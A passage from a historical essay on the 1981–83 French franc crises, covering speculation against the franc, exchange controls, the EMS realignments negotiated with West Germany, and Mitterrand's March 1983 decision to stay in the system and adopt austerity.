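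Speculators against the franc had little to lose. If there was no realignment, they lost the interest on the francs they had borrowed, and perhaps a little more if the franc recovered within its band. At 20 per cent a year, a week's interest was about 0.4 per cent. To justify that cost, the chance of a realignment during the week had to be better than about one in twenty for a gain of 8.2 per cent, or about one in nine for a gain of 3.4 per cent.

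Ministers usually realigned exchange rates at weekends, when the markets were closed. Cross found that in the autumn and winter of 1982, speculators sold francs most heavily just before weekends. They could buy them back on Monday if ministers had done nothing.

Galy proposed to remove the certain profit by making the old and new bands overlap, so that the market price might be the same on the Monday after a change as on the Friday before. Governments would have to keep each change in the central rate between two currencies below 4.5 per cent, twice the margin of 2.25 per cent, and central banks would have to let a weak currency fall to the bottom of its band beforehand. The old and new bands for the franc and the mark did not overlap in March 1983, and they were even further apart in June 1982, when the central rate moved by 10.6 per cent. Anyone who had bought marks before either weekend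 was sure of a gain, not counting interest.

### The exchange controls

A law of December 1966 made financial dealings with other countries free in principle but let the government restore controls by decree. The government used this power after the unrest of May 1968, and the main features of the system stayed in place into the 1980s. The Socialists tightened it from May 1981. Controls were tightest in March 1983, according to Drumetz's paper for the Bank for International Settlements, *France's experience of exchange controls and liberalisation*.

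All payments to other countries had to go through a small number of authorised banks, which checked the paperwork. The main rules, mostly as Galy describes them, were these:

- Residents could not hold bank accounts abroad or send money out of the country to build up savings there.
- Residents could take or send abroad only modest sums for holidays, business trips or studies, usually with documents to prove the purpose. In March 1983 the government cut the holiday allowance to 2,000 francs a year for an adult.
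- Exporters had to bring their foreign earnings home and sell them for francs. Before the government eased the rule in 1986, they could keep the currency for only eight days, and at times they had to sell it in advance, as soon as they shipped the goods.
- Importers could buy foreign currency to pay for goods, but the government limited how far ahead they could buy it. Over the years the limit varied between one and six months, and it was especially strict from 1981. In March 1983, according to Drumetz, the government banned importers and exporters from all forward dealing, meaning any purchase or sale of currency for a future date.
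- Residents, including banks, could not lend francs to non-residents or agree to buy francs from them at a future date.
- From 1981, residents who wanted foreign shares or bonds had to buy the currency on a separate market, the *devise-titre*. The sellers there were other residents who had sold foreign securities, so these purchases did not drain the reserves, but buyers paid more than the official rate.
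- Companies needed permission for most direct investment outside the European Community, and individuals needed it to buy property abroad.
- Banks could not increase their own net holdings of foreign currency without the Bank of France's approval.

The rules for exporters and importers dealt with leads and lags. The ban on lending francs abroad was probably the most effective measure against speculators, because it cut off their main source of borrowed francs.

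The travel limits attracted attention out of proportion to the money they saved. In a 1984 Bank of France study that Galy summarises, Voisin estimated how French spending on foreign travel had depended on incomes and prices between 1970 and 1982, and used the result to predict spending in 1983. The official figure was about 13 per cent lower than the prediction. The gap is a fair estimate of the limits' effect on spending if tourists obeyed the rules, but any family that hid banknotes in its luggage reduced the recorded figure without spending less.

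The controls also affected companies unevenly. Drumetz reports that large banks and firms won exemptions by arguing that the rules put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors, while small ones had to comply. Large firms also tended to have the most foreign business and the most ways to move money, so exempting them weakened the controls where they mattered most.

### Franc interest rates inside and outside France

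Banks outside France also took deposits and made loans in francs, called Eurofrancs, which were not subject to French banking rules. Since French banks could not lend francs to non-residents, a speculator in London had to borrow from the limited stock already abroad. When traders expected a devaluation, the Eurofranc interest rate could climb towards the break-even rates in the table while rates in Paris hardly moved.

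The gap between the two rates is a test of the controls. Suppose the three-month rate is 13 per cent in Paris and 25 per cent in London. A French bank that moves 100 million francs to London earns an extra 3 million over the three months. If banks can do this easily, they will keep doing it until the rates are nearly equal. A lasting gap therefore means banks are obeying the law or getting round it would cost them at least 3 million. In *On the Franc*, Frankel (1982) found that the usual link between interest rates at home and abroad fitted French data only with an extra term, which he compared to a tax on foreign assets.

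A narrow gap is harder to interpret, because it may mean either that controls leak or just that nobody expects a devaluation that month. Spain's controls clearly leaked in 1992. The Bank of Spain made banks leave an interest-free deposit with it when they lent pesetas to non-residents through swaps, which speculators commonly used. According to Eichengreen and colleagues, the gap between peseta interest rates in Spain and abroad fell below one percentage point within a week, because Spanish banks sent pesetas to their London subsidiaries by other means. The French ban was broader, covering every kind of lending, and lasted for years.

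Galy also tested the separation by checking whether high interest rates on the franc matched its later fall on average, as they should if money moves freely and investors ask no extra reward for risk. Rates inside France failed this test, but he could not reject such a match for Eurofranc rates. Expectations of devaluation therefore affected the cost of borrowing francs abroad without fully reaching French borrowers. But the controls did not cut France off entirely. Changes in German short-term interest rates helped predict changes in French ones from March 1979 to July 1985, though they had not done so before the EMS began.

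The most important leak Galy documents ran through ordinary invoices. A French importer who could not buy marks in advance could ask the German supplier to charge in francs. The supplier then carried the risk of a devaluation, sold the expected francs forward on the Eurofranc market, and added the cost to the price. If three-month Eurofranc rates were 20 percentage points above mark rates, this protection cost about 5 per cent of the bill. Importers paid in francs for an average of 33.4 per cent of their purchases between 1972 and 1981, and 38.3 per cent between 1982 and 1984. Galy concludes that the controls worked less by rationing foreign currency than by making it more expensive, which was awkward for a government trying to reduce inflation.

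His comparison with other countries is less convincing. Between 1981 and 1984, private short-term flows varied slightly more in France than in West Germany, which had no controls, and French reserves varied much more. Galy takes this as a sign that controls had limited effect. But West Germany had low inflation and a strong currency, so few people were trying to move their money out of marks. The comparison therefore cannot show how much money would have left France without controls.

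Eichengreen and colleagues had a larger sample of 22 countries over about 25 years. They identified attacks on a currency from sudden changes in its exchange rate, the country's reserves and its interest rates, all measured against West Germany's. Attacks were more common in countries with controls, and those countries still lost reserves and had to raise interest rates. But their governments had been able to run looser policies. Around the time of an attack, countries with controls had a money supply growing 1.9 per cent a year faster than West Germany's, while in countries without controls it was growing 6.6 per cent more slowly. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since a government with a weak currency is more likely to want controls. The data also recorded whether a country had controls but not how strict they were.

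Ewenczyk and Davanne (1989), in *Mouvements de capitaux et crises de change au début des années quatre-vingt*, studied the Bank of France's balance-of-payments statistics for 1981 to 1986 and conclude that controls restrained the most speculative movements of money but could not prevent devaluations that France's worsening foreign accounts had made necessary. Galy and Drumetz also think controls could only delay a realignment. The delay had some value because it gave ministers time to negotiate with other governments before the reserves ran out.

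### Intervention, interest rates and foreign loans

When selling of the franc resumed in mid-August 1982, the Bank of France sold both dollars and marks to support it. By the end of September, the bank's foreign currency reserves had fallen by $2.3 billion to $11 billion. The government then announced a ten-year, $4 billion loan from a group of international banks. Selling grew heavy again from late November, when the dollar weakened and investors moved into marks, and the Bank of France stepped up its intervention.

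The Bank of France also chose to keep the franc close to its central rate against the mark. According to Cross, the franc's lowest rate in December was 2.8385 to the mark, only about an eighth of one per cent below the central rate. The bank may have feared that a visible slide would cause more selling, but this policy made the speculators' bet more attractive. A speculator who sold francs at the central rate before the March 1983 realignment, and bought them back at the top of the new band, gained 5.8 per cent. If the bank had first let the franc fall to the bottom of its old band, the gain would have been 3.4 per cent.

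Higher interest rates would have made it more expensive to bet against the franc, but they would also have hurt French firms. Drumetz explains that the authorities kept rates artificially low because firms' finances were poor, and restrained credit by limiting bank lending. Exchange controls made this policy possible. In late 1982 the authorities still lowered rates quickly whenever pressure on the franc eased, even as they tightened the lending limits. They therefore relied heavily on reserves to defend the franc, and those reserves depended on loans.

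At the end of January 1983, France reported foreign currency reserves of 17.6 billion dollars, 6.6 billion more than four months earlier, even though the Bank of France had spent much of the winter buying francs. The increase came from borrowing, according to two confidential notes by Élisabeth Guigou, an adviser to Mitterrand, which Eloire and Dallery found in the presidential archives. On 7 January, Guigou wrote that the reserves consisted entirely of borrowed money. On 24 January, she put France's net foreign borrowing in 1982 at between 9 and 12 billion dollars. Advocates of austerity later used such figures in the argument over leaving the EMS.

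Published figures support Guigou's range. In February 1983, Delors said that France's public external debt had risen by 8.8 billion dollars in 1982, not counting the 4 billion dollar bank loan. Together these come to 12.8 billion dollars, slightly above her range, but she was counting net debt, and the government may not have drawn the whole loan by the end of the year.

France's current account deficit in 1982 was about 12 billion dollars, according to Cross, nearly the same as the increase in public debt. France would therefore have had to borrow heavily that year even without speculation against the franc. Speculation determined when the Bank of France needed the money and forced it to keep more on hand than the deficit alone required.

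Galy notes that the Bank of France made wide use of currency swaps with French banks to smooth its official reserve figures. In a swap, it could take dollars from a bank for a fixed period and give francs in exchange, which raised its reserves until it had to return the dollars. A trader who looked only at the monthly reserve total could not tell how much the Bank of France had spent.

### How an expected devaluation can bring itself about

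In his November 1981 note on the growing trade deficit, Jérôme Vignon also warned ministers that the franc might soon come under heavy pressure again, because the October devaluation had not yet had time to work. Eloire and Dallery read his note as expressing fear of a self-fulfilling spiral, in which traders see the deficit, expect another devaluation, and sell francs. The Bank of France then spends reserves to hold the exchange rate. Other traders notice the falling reserves and sell too, until the government has to devalue sooner than its own policies would have required.

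Suppose the central bank has 12 billion dollars and ten investors could each sell 2 billion dollars' worth of francs. If three sell, the bank can buy all their francs, the exchange rate holds, and the sellers lose a little interest. If seven sell, the bank runs out of dollars, the franc falls, and the sellers make a profit. Each investor therefore gains from selling only if enough others sell too, so the franc can survive or collapse with the same trade balance and government policy.

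The outcome depends on expectations only while reserves are neither very high nor very low. The bank could buy everything the ten investors had to sell if it held 25 billion dollars, but one seller would be enough to bring down the franc if it held 1.5 billion. A country becomes easier to attack as its deficit gradually reduces its reserves, and borrowing more helps only partly because traders know the central bank must repay the loans. Cross reports that in late November 1982, two months after the government announced its 4 billion dollar loan, traders were already worried about whether France's reserves were adequate.

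Raising interest rates to defend a currency can start a similar spiral. *Fragilité des systèmes de change fixe et contrôle des capitaux* (Jeanne and Bensaïd, 1996) models a case in which raising rates above a certain level harms the government, and traders do not know how much harm it will bear before it gives up. Higher rates make the defence more painful, so traders have reason to keep selling and find out where the government's limit lies. French firms were in poor financial shape, so traders could reasonably guess that the limit in France was low.

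Fear of a devaluation could also raise French prices, because it led foreign suppliers to charge more when they invoiced in francs. The extra inflation then gave the government more reason to devalue.

However, the franc was already overvalued before these attacks began, and Ewenczyk and Davanne are probably right that France had to devalue in any case. Speculators had more influence over when it devalued than over whether it had to. In mid-January 1983 they sold fewer francs because they had concluded that ministers would not realign exchange rates before the March elections in France and West Germany.

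## Three devaluations and the bargaining with West Germany

France could devalue within the EMS only by negotiating, because every member had to agree to a realignment. Realignments were routine. *Better Than the Euro?* (Höpner and Spielau, 2017) reports 62 changes to members' central rates between 1979 and 1998, counting each currency separately. But any government whose consent France needed could ask for something in return. West Germany's consent mattered most, because people who sold francs were mainly buying marks.

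France promised its partners little when it devalued the franc in October 1981. It promised a plan against inflation when it devalued again in June 1982, and much harsher austerity in March 1983, after threatening to leave the European Monetary System. Together the three realignments raised the price of a mark in francs by 30 per cent.

### An old quarrel about who should adjust

The franc had been weak since the unrest of May 1968. French governments had argued ever since that countries with strong currencies should help support weak ones, while German governments replied that countries with high inflation should bring it down first. *Common Currency and Neoliberal Turn?* (Warlouzet, 2026) traces this dispute through two decades of European negotiations. The dispute had little to do with socialism. In April 1976, just after the franc had left the snake, the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt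 refused to give Giscard d'Estaing even a declaration of European solidarity.

The Bundesbank's duty to buy francs at the edge of the band formally met the French demand. But creating marks to buy francs could upset the targets the bank had set since 1974 for the amount of money in the German economy. According to Höpner and Spielau, Schmidt privately agreed before the EMS began that the bank could stop supporting weak currencies if that support threatened its control of inflation. French ministers therefore could not be sure how long German support would last.

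The founders of the EMS had also planned a European Monetary Fund, which might have given France a more dependable source of help. Schmidt and the Bundesbank's president, Karl Otto Pöhl, opposed it. Giscard d'Estaing also did not want to hand over that much national power, and Mitterrand's government showed no interest. In 1981 it dropped a reference to stronger "monetary solidarity" from the final version of its memorandum on Europe, and two years later it had to bargain for that solidarity during a crisis.

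### October 1981 and June 1982

The franc fell to the bottom of its band on 11 May 1981, the day after Mitterrand's election. The Bank of France spent 5 billion dollars, a third of its foreign exchange reserves, and raised its discount rate to a record 18 per cent, according to *Le couple Mitterrand-Kohl* (Allemand, 2013). Mitterrand and Schmidt devoted much of their first meeting, on 24 May, to the franc, and the Bundesbank agreed to help steady it. But when pressure grew again in the autumn, the Bundesbank refused to make marks less attractive to hold by cutting its interest rates.

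Governments also had to settle how much of each change would come from raising the mark and how much from lowering the franc. Raising only the mark makes German exporters less competitive throughout the EMS, but the franc keeps its value against the lira and the guilder, so French ministers can say that they have not devalued. If only the franc falls, France pays more for imports from every other member. The table shows how the governments divided the changes.

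| | October 1981 | June 1982 | March 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franc | −3% | −5.75% | −2.5% |
| Mark | +5.5% | +4.25% | +5.5% |
| Rise in the price of a mark in francs | 8.8% | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Central rate, francs per mark | 2.36 to 2.56 | 2.56 to 2.83 | 2.83 to 3.07 |
| Main French measures | Spending freeze of 15 billion francs | Price and wage freeze, limit on the budget deficit | Cut of 65 billion francs in domestic demand |

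In October 1981 the mark's rise accounted for nearly two thirds of the change in the exchange rate between the franc and the mark, and the deal included no general plan against inflation. Fulla describes Delors's spending freeze that month as a victory for Delors in an argument within the French government.

The agreement did not close the inflation gap that had caused the problem. French prices were still rising more than six percentage points a year faster than German ones, enough to cancel an 8.8 per cent change in the exchange rate in about a year and a half. France's partners therefore had reason to ask about inflation before they agreed to another devaluation.

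They also applied pressure between realignments. Galeazzi and Duchaussoy find that two Community bodies, the Monetary Committee and the committee of central bank governors, were among the sharpest critics of French policy, especially of the growing budget deficit. The Bundesbank had great influence in both. In December 1981 the French embassy in West Germany reported to the finance ministry and the Bank of France that the Germans accepted that France needed to catch up on social policy but thought the attempt unlikely to succeed in a world recession. They also thought France was moving away from its partners when the Community was supposed to be converging.

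In June 1982 the French government accompanied the devaluation with a plan that froze prices and most wages until the end of October and promised to keep the 1983 budget deficit to 3 per cent of GDP, as Mitterrand's diplomatic adviser Védrine (1996) recalls in *Les mondes de François Mitterrand*. Allemand sees the plan as a response to the G7 summit that Mitterrand had hosted at Versailles a few days earlier. The exchange rate between the franc and the mark changed more than it had in October 1981, but more than half of the change came from lowering the franc, and the mark did not rise by more than it had then, despite the new French promises.

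### The talks of March 1983

Helmut Kohl, a Christian Democrat, replaced Schmidt as chancellor in October 1982 and won a general election on 6 March 1983. On the same day, the French left did badly in the first round of municipal elections. The mark rose and the franc fell. According to Allemand, the Bank of France spent 23 billion francs in one week to support the franc.

Mitterrand wanted the Germans to raise the mark quickly by 8 or 9 per cent and hoped to avoid devaluing the franc. He also asked for German monetary support and for a German stimulus package, which would have helped French exporters.

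The request for a stimulus had little chance. At a G7 summit in Bonn in July 1978, Schmidt had given way to foreign pressure and promised a stimulus of up to 1 per cent of GDP. The second oil shock followed, and West Germany ran a current account deficit around 1980. In February 1981 the Bundesbank had to take emergency measures to support the mark. Schmidt blamed the deficit partly on the stimulus. Warlouzet thinks the deficit's causes were mostly temporary, such as higher oil prices and spending by German tourists abroad, but the experience convinced Schmidt that joint expansion was too risky.

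On 17 March the new German finance minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, flew secretly to a French military airfield and entered the presidential palace by a side door. If traders had learned of the visit, they would have guessed that a realignment was close. To keep it secret, the French had a friend of Mitterrand's interpret instead of a professional. Höpner and Spielau take these details from Stoltenberg's memoirs. Stoltenberg told the French that West Germany would revalue only if France also devalued.

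The German cabinet discussed the matter in Bonn the next day. Warlouzet reports that Stoltenberg wanted to help because he feared that France really would leave the EMS. Delors had also confirmed that France might restrict imports without German support. Kohl and his economics minister, Otto von Lambsdorff, wanted to keep the franc in the system, but they agreed with Stoltenberg that the mark should not carry the whole adjustment. But Pöhl did not think a French exit would be especially tragic, and he doubted that France would hurt itself by turning to protectionism. Kohl decided in favour of support.

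Finance ministers and central bank heads then negotiated for 48 hours in Brussels, breaking repeatedly to meet privately and consult their governments. The French side blamed West Germany for most of the trouble in the EMS and said that France would leave if the Germans did not change their position. Delors later claimed that Belgium and Britain had supported him, although Britain did not take part in the exchange-rate arrangement.

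On 21 March they agreed to change the value of every currency. Besides the mark, the guilder rose by 3.5 per cent, the Danish krone by 2.5, and the Belgian and Luxembourg francs by 1.5. The French franc and the lira fell by 2.5 per cent and the Irish pound by 3.5. In French francs, a guilder therefore cost 6.2 per cent more and a Belgian franc 4.1 per cent more, while the price of the lira did not change.

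Mitterrand had wanted the franc's rate against the mark to change by 8 to 9 per cent, and it changed by 8.2 per cent. But France had to devalue, which he had wanted to avoid, and he did not get a German stimulus. The Bundesbank helped a little by lowering its interest rates slightly and selling marks. In return, the French government promised to balance its external payments within two years and to cut household consumption and state spending by 65 billion francs, about 2 per cent of national product. Kohl wrote to Mitterrand the same day and linked German solidarity to French action against inflation and protectionism.

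It is hard to judge how much the threat to leave achieved. According to Védrine, Mitterrand weighed the two options for four days and then made a show of hesitation to get as much as possible from the Germans. Stoltenberg took the threat seriously, but Pöhl doubted it, with good reason. On 21 February Élisabeth Guigou had warned Mitterrand that France had borrowed so heavily in 1982 that it could no longer borrow abroad without conditions. If the franc left the EMS, she wrote, France would need money from the Community or the IMF before the end of the year, and the lenders would impose a recovery plan. The German ministers presumably did not know of her note, and could have driven a harder bargain if they had.

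### The Community loan

France stayed in the EMS and had to borrow from the Community anyway. The *Council Decision of 16 May 1983 concerning a Community loan* (Council of the European Communities, 1983) granted France a loan of 4 billion ECU, roughly 27 billion francs, or a little over a quarter of the 1982 trade deficit. The Community would borrow the money and pass it on to France in one payment.

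The Council granted the loan on the basis that France would carry out the economic and monetary measures in an "adjustment programme" it had presented. This was milder than Guigou had feared, because the French government had already adopted its austerity plan on 25 March, more than seven weeks before the decision. The Community also had less control than the IMF usually has, because it paid out the loan all at once. The IMF generally lends in instalments and can withhold the next one if a government abandons its programme. If France had changed course in 1984, it would have broken its word to its partners, but they would have had no instalment left to withhold.

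### What West Germany stood to lose

France and West Germany were each other's largest customer and supplier. According to Galeazzi and Duchaussoy, France's trade deficit with West Germany rose from 23.2 billion francs in 1981 to 39.1 billion in 1982. Cross reports that German firms' new orders from abroad had fallen. French import restrictions would have hurt German manufacturers when they had few other places to sell.

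German exporters also had reason to prefer an agreed rise in the mark to a floating franc. At central rates, the realignment raised the price of a 10,000-mark machine from about 28,300 francs to 30,700. If the franc had floated and the mark had risen by, say, 25 per cent, the machine would have cost about 35,400 francs, and the manufacturer could not have known its price in francs the next month. Allemand counts the greater stability of agreed exchange rates among the benefits West Germany got from the deal.

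Revaluation probably did less harm than exporters feared. Höpner and Spielau compared the years before and after every EMS realignment. Countries that revalued had an average current account surplus of 0.5 per cent of GDP in the year of the change and 1.4 per cent five years later, and their growth also picked up. Countries that devalued reduced their average deficit from 2.1 per cent in the year before the change to 0.8 per cent two years after it. These averages cover two decades in which inflation was falling almost everywhere, so they cannot isolate the effect of the 1983 realignment, but they show no sign that helping countries with weak currencies did serious harm to those with strong ones.

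Kohl had political reasons too. The snake had shrunk to a small group of currencies around the mark after France and Italy left it in the 1970s, and a French exit could have done the same to the EMS. In his memoirs, Kohl called the March 1983 agreement more than an exchange-rate correction.

The Cold War gave Kohl another reason to keep on good terms with Mitterrand. The United States and its allies planned to station new American medium-range nuclear missiles in West Germany in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles, and many West Germans objected. On 20 January 1983, about six weeks before the German election, Mitterrand urged the Bundestag, the West German parliament, to accept them. The CVCE, a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, presents the speech as political support for Kohl. Wenkel, in *Resuming European Détente and European Integration*, considers French diplomacy decisive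 throughout the missile crisis.

Mitterrand also had security reasons for staying in the EMS. According to Fulla, the historian Frédéric Bozo argues that the missile crisis had weakened German confidence in Europe and that Mitterrand wanted to show Kohl that France was still committed to Europe. Mitterrand had just helped Kohl's government, which gave Kohl a reason to return the favour and Mitterrand a reason not to weaken that government.

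Evidence of a direct trade is thin, however. In Warlouzet's account of the cabinet meeting of 18 March, the ministers argued about the EMS and protectionism and did not mention missiles. Kohl may not have needed to mention them, but the economic risks alone could explain his decision. The missile crisis is better understood as part of the background that made both leaders want an agreement.

### Did West Germany impose austerity?

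According to the CVCE, France had to promise more rigorous policies to obtain West Germany's monetary support. Lionel Jospin, who led the Socialist Party at the time, said in 1988 that Mitterrand had felt he was submitting to a penalty imposed from abroad. The Germans may even have negotiated over particular taxes. Moss (1998), in *Economic and Monetary Union and the Social Divide in France*, writes that they demanded higher social security taxes and that the French introduced an income surcharge instead. His sources are journalists' books and the published diary of Mitterrand's adviser Jacques Attali, so this claim is less certain than the terms of the realignment.

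Many French officials already wanted restraint. The Bank of France disagreed deeply with the government's economic policy, and its governor sat with the other central bankers who were criticising that policy. Before the June 1982 plan, the finance ministry's forecasting department was praising "the German example" of limiting the budget deficit. Fulla thinks such comparisons let civil servants criticise the expansion without attacking it openly. Robert Lion, who ran Mauroy's office, said after a cabinet meeting in March 1982 that France must not appear to be taking the "British road" of complacency. Britain had been forced to turn to the IMF in 1976.

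Eloire (2020), in *France's 1983 "turn toward austerity" as a regulatory process*, treats the turn as a collective decision that ministers, advisers and civil servants within the French state reached through argument and cooperation. He objects to explanations that rely only on outside pressure or on a change of ideology among the elite.

Germann, in *Unwitting Architect*, argues instead that West German governments unintentionally spread a harsher form of capitalism abroad while trying to manage an economic crisis at home. The Bundesbank's refusal to cut interest rates in October 1981 fits this argument well, because high German rates put pressure on the franc whatever the Bundesbank thought of French pensions or public jobs. Kohl's letter of March 1983 fits less well, because he deliberately tied German help to French policy.

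In *The spectre of the 1983 French financial crisis*, Warlouzet draws on German, British and French government archives and those of the Bundesbank. He concludes that fear of a financial crisis and of IMF intervention caused the turn, and that negotiations between France and West Germany largely resolved the danger. On his account, the two countries' policies converged, but France could still keep much of its social policy. This explanation fits the evidence best. German ministers insisted that France act against inflation, but French ministers and officials designed the plan, and many of them had wanted something like it for over a year. The German demand mattered because it gave them a deadline and a strong argument against colleagues who still resisted.

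French leaders had also chosen to expose themselves to this kind of pressure. Warlouzet calls the EMS a "voluntary constraint", which Giscard d'Estaing's government accepted partly to help it fight inflation. Giscard's adviser on international economic affairs wrote that membership made controlling the public finances "absolutely essential". Mitterrand's government inherited that commitment in 1981 and chose to keep it while starting an expansion that made it much harder to honour.

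## How Mitterrand decided in March 1983

Only Mitterrand could decide whether the franc stayed in the EMS, and for months he heard conflicting advice from two groups. A loose circle of ministers, aides and businessmen wanted to float the franc. Advisers on the staffs of the president, the prime minister and the finance minister wanted to keep it in the system and restrain spending.

Very few people took part in the dispute over economic policy. Eloire searched archives, memoirs and journalists' books for anyone who had taken a side between 1981 and 1983, and found 34 people, including Mitterrand. He then read books by or about leaders of the Socialist and Communist parties, the unions and the employers' federation, and found no one to add. The public learned of the dispute on 14 March 1983, a week before Mitterrand settled it, when the journalist Serge July described it in the newspaper *Libération*.

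### The evening visitors and the advisers

In August 1982 Mitterrand asked Jacques Attali to assemble an informal group to discuss economic policy. Its members met the president in the evening in the library of the Élysée, his official residence, and Mauroy nicknamed them the evening visitors. Four were ministers: Fabius, Bérégovoy, Chevènement and Gaston Defferre, who ran the interior ministry. Alain Boublil, André Rousselet and Charles Salzmann were advisers to Mitterrand. Jean Riboud headed the oil services company Schlumberger, and Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber was a press owner and commentator.

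The group wanted to float the franc, lower the charges that companies paid and encourage investment, but its members had different aims. According to Eloire, Riboud and Servan-Schreiber mainly hoped to free French companies from European constraints, while Fabius, Bérégovoy and Chevènement cared more about loosening the limits on the currency. Riboud's plan also differed substantially from the programme on which the Socialists had won the election. In a 1989 interview that Védrine quotes, Chevènement admitted that he and his allies had never worked out their alternative properly.

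Mitterrand liked the idea because he resented the EMS. He complained that it took control of policy away from France, to Germany's benefit. He also distrusted financial experts. Guigou recalled that he suspected she and her colleagues agreed with one another because they had all been to the same school.

Her colleagues worked in three different offices. A French minister has a *cabinet*, a small personal staff that writes notes, prepares decisions and deals with the civil service. The main opponents of floating were:

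- at the Élysée, François-Xavier Stasse, Élisabeth Guigou, Christian Sautter, Jean-Louis Bianco and, eventually, Attali;
- in Mauroy's cabinet, Jean Peyrelevade, Henri Guillaume, Bernard Brunhes and Daniel Lebègue, who later moved to the Treasury;
- in Delors's cabinet, Philippe Lagayette.

At first they hardly worked together. Peyrelevade remembered looking for allies after the October 1981 devaluation, partly against Attali, whom he accused of feeding the president illusions, and finding Lagayette and Stasse. Mauroy once sent Mitterrand a memo in favour of austerity and kept it from Attali and Bérégovoy in case they attacked it. But by October 1982, Sautter was sending his notes of a lunch with Delors to colleagues in all three cabinets. On 4 March 1983, Guigou took seven pages of notes at a lunch with Peyrelevade and Lagayette.

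### How defending the franc became an aim

Eloire and Dallery selected about 170 documents from the files of Stasse, Guigou, Sautter and Bianco, and analysed 46 of them closely. They looked at the statistics the writers cited, their policy aims, the economic theory behind their reasoning, and their disagreements with one another.

On 19 March 1982 Stasse recommended the tightest possible budget, arguing that only *rigueur* (austerity) could protect the franc. Governments normally treat the exchange rate as a means to other goals, devaluing, for example, to export more and create jobs. Stasse instead made protecting the exchange rate the goal of budget policy. He was not yet sure of himself, since he also wrote that squeezing demand would raise unemployment and that continuing the expansion would bring a financial crisis. He thought both courses faced obstacles that were probably insurmountable.

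Boublil replied that Stasse was exaggerating the danger. In a note of 5 April he complained that the left had a guilt complex about money and that ministers were starting to sound like Raymond Barre. The next day Jacques Fournier, an adviser to Mauroy, warned that if the government went any further in this direction, it might have to give up its original priority, employment.

At this stage some later opponents of floating were still willing to consider it. On 26 May Attali wrote that France needed a 12 per cent change in the franc's rate against the mark, and should float if it could not get one. On 4 June Sautter wrote that leaving the EMS was not completely out of the question. The June realignment changed the rate by a little less than Attali had wanted.

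By December the advisers had stopped hedging. On 3 December Boublil proposed letting the budget deficit grow from 3 to 4 per cent of national product over two years. Guigou replied that his ideas would give France a "cardiac arrest" within six months, because the external deficit would explode. A week later Stasse predicted that such a policy would lead France to the IMF within eighteen months. On 13 December Sautter called leaving the EMS the worst solution of all.

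They now expected growth to widen the trade deficit and set off selling of the franc until the reserves ran out. France would then have to leave the EMS and borrow from the IMF, which would dictate its policy. Anyone who accepted this sequence had to watch mainly the trade deficit in current prices and the reserves. Both looked alarming that winter, especially after Guigou's January note on the borrowed reserves. Growth and employment, where Boublil could point to some success, counted for less.

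Eloire and Dallery think the advisers chose these figures to win the argument, but the advisers may have been looking at what frightened them most. On 10 January 1983 Sautter estimated that the franc would fall by about 10 per cent if it left the EMS immediately, which would make France's foreign debt harder to repay. Guigou put French borrowing abroad in 1982 at 90 billion francs. If France owed all of that in foreign currency, a 10 per cent fall in the franc would add 10 billion francs to the cost of repaying it.

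Mitterrand was not convinced. On 25 February he asked Stasse, one of the firmest opponents of floating, to find the statement Giscard d'Estaing had made in January 1974 to justify taking the franc out of the snake, apparently because he wanted a precedent. Stasse warned him of "very serious drawbacks" and, in a note of 3 March, argued that floating would reduce the government's freedom because a weaker franc would automatically raise prices and worsen the trade balance.

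### From the first round of voting to 23 March

Stasse also tried to persuade the ministers who disagreed with him. On 4 March, two days before the first round of the municipal elections, he wrote to Bérégovoy by hand, as a friend, with his thoughts on leaving the EMS.

The bad first round and the fall in the franc on 6 March made the decision urgent. By 8 March there was a written plan for managing the economy after an exit, and a copy survives in Guigou's files. Floating was now more than a slogan, although the evening visitors had waited until very late to produce a detailed policy.

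After the second round on 13 March, Mitterrand began eight days of intensive consultations. Both camps had been talking to the press. Riboud owned shares in *Libération* and regularly gave information to its editor, Serge July, as did Attali. By the usual account, Mitterrand asked Mauroy to stay on as prime minister and float the franc, and Mauroy refused. Mauroy later explained that the franc might have fallen very far, especially against the dollar, which would have made imports more expensive and raised inflation.

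Mitterrand may have made up his mind by about 17 March, the day of Stoltenberg's secret visit, if the four days of real hesitation that Védrine describes began on the 13th. France's threat during the Brussels talks to leave the European Monetary System would then have been mostly a bluff. But the dates are not firm enough to prove this, and Attali remembered the period as one of harassment by those who wanted to leave, which suggests that they still thought they could win.

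During these days the group lost two of its most important ministers, Fabius and Bérégovoy, who backed away from floating. Mitterrand approved the realignment and the austerity plan on 21 March. On 22 March Stasse wrote to Fabius, hoping to make a few last points before the president decided on the economic measures. On the evening of 23 March Mitterrand said on television that he did not want to isolate France from the European Community, and that the government had to fight unemployment, inflation and the external deficit.

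He had given Attali a similar explanation in February, saying he was torn between building Europe and social justice. He thought the EMS was necessary for the first but limited what he could do for the second. Among other Socialists, Jospin agreed that Europe was a motive but added that Mitterrand saw leaving the EMS as a leap into the unknown, with no guarantee that it would improve the trade balance. Chevènement believed that Mitterrand chose the conventional policy because he feared that the left would lose power for good if the alternative failed. These motives are compatible, and all of them made a half-finished plan to float the franc look like a poor risk.

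### The Treasury's briefing to Fabius

In the best-known story about that week, Michel Camdessus, the director of the Treasury, told Fabius how little foreign currency France had left, and Fabius changed sides. If the story is true, a single conversation with an official helped decide the matter.

The evidence for this account is weak. The summary of Camdessus's filmed recollections in CVCE's *Interview with Michel Camdessus* (2015) credits Delors's advice for the decision and mentions neither Fabius nor any figure for the reserves. Eloire records that Fabius backed down but does not mention a briefing, and Eloire and Dallery cite no Treasury paper prepared for one.

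The Bank of France spent a little over 3 billion dollars in its week of heavy intervention in March. At that rate, the reserves reported at the end of January would have lasted about five weeks, so France was not within days of running out of foreign currency unless it had lost far more in February and early March. But since France had borrowed its reserves, Camdessus could truthfully have said that it had nothing of its own left to spend.

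Fabius had also probably heard about the problem already. His adviser Patrick Ponsolle followed the franc closely and had written in May 1982 that the results of the government's economic policy were unacceptable and that the government should change direction. A briefing may have given Fabius a reason, or an excuse, to abandon a position that his staff already doubted.

### Memoirs and archives

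Much of what people believe about March 1983 comes from *La Décennie Mitterrand*, a 1990 book by the journalists Pierre Favier and Michel Martin-Roland. They interviewed many of those involved and saw confidential papers. Fulla criticises them for quoting documents without context and for several mistakes. He also cites a warning from the historian Matthieu Tracol, who found that participants later used the book to support their own memories, even where it was wrong.

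Several memoirs that agree may therefore all depend on the same two journalists, Favier and Martin-Roland. Védrine, who worked at the Élysée at the time, refers readers to their book and to Attali's diary for the details of the consultations. The story that Mitterrand noticed Fabius and Bérégovoy retreating, and drew his own conclusion, also comes from the two journalists.

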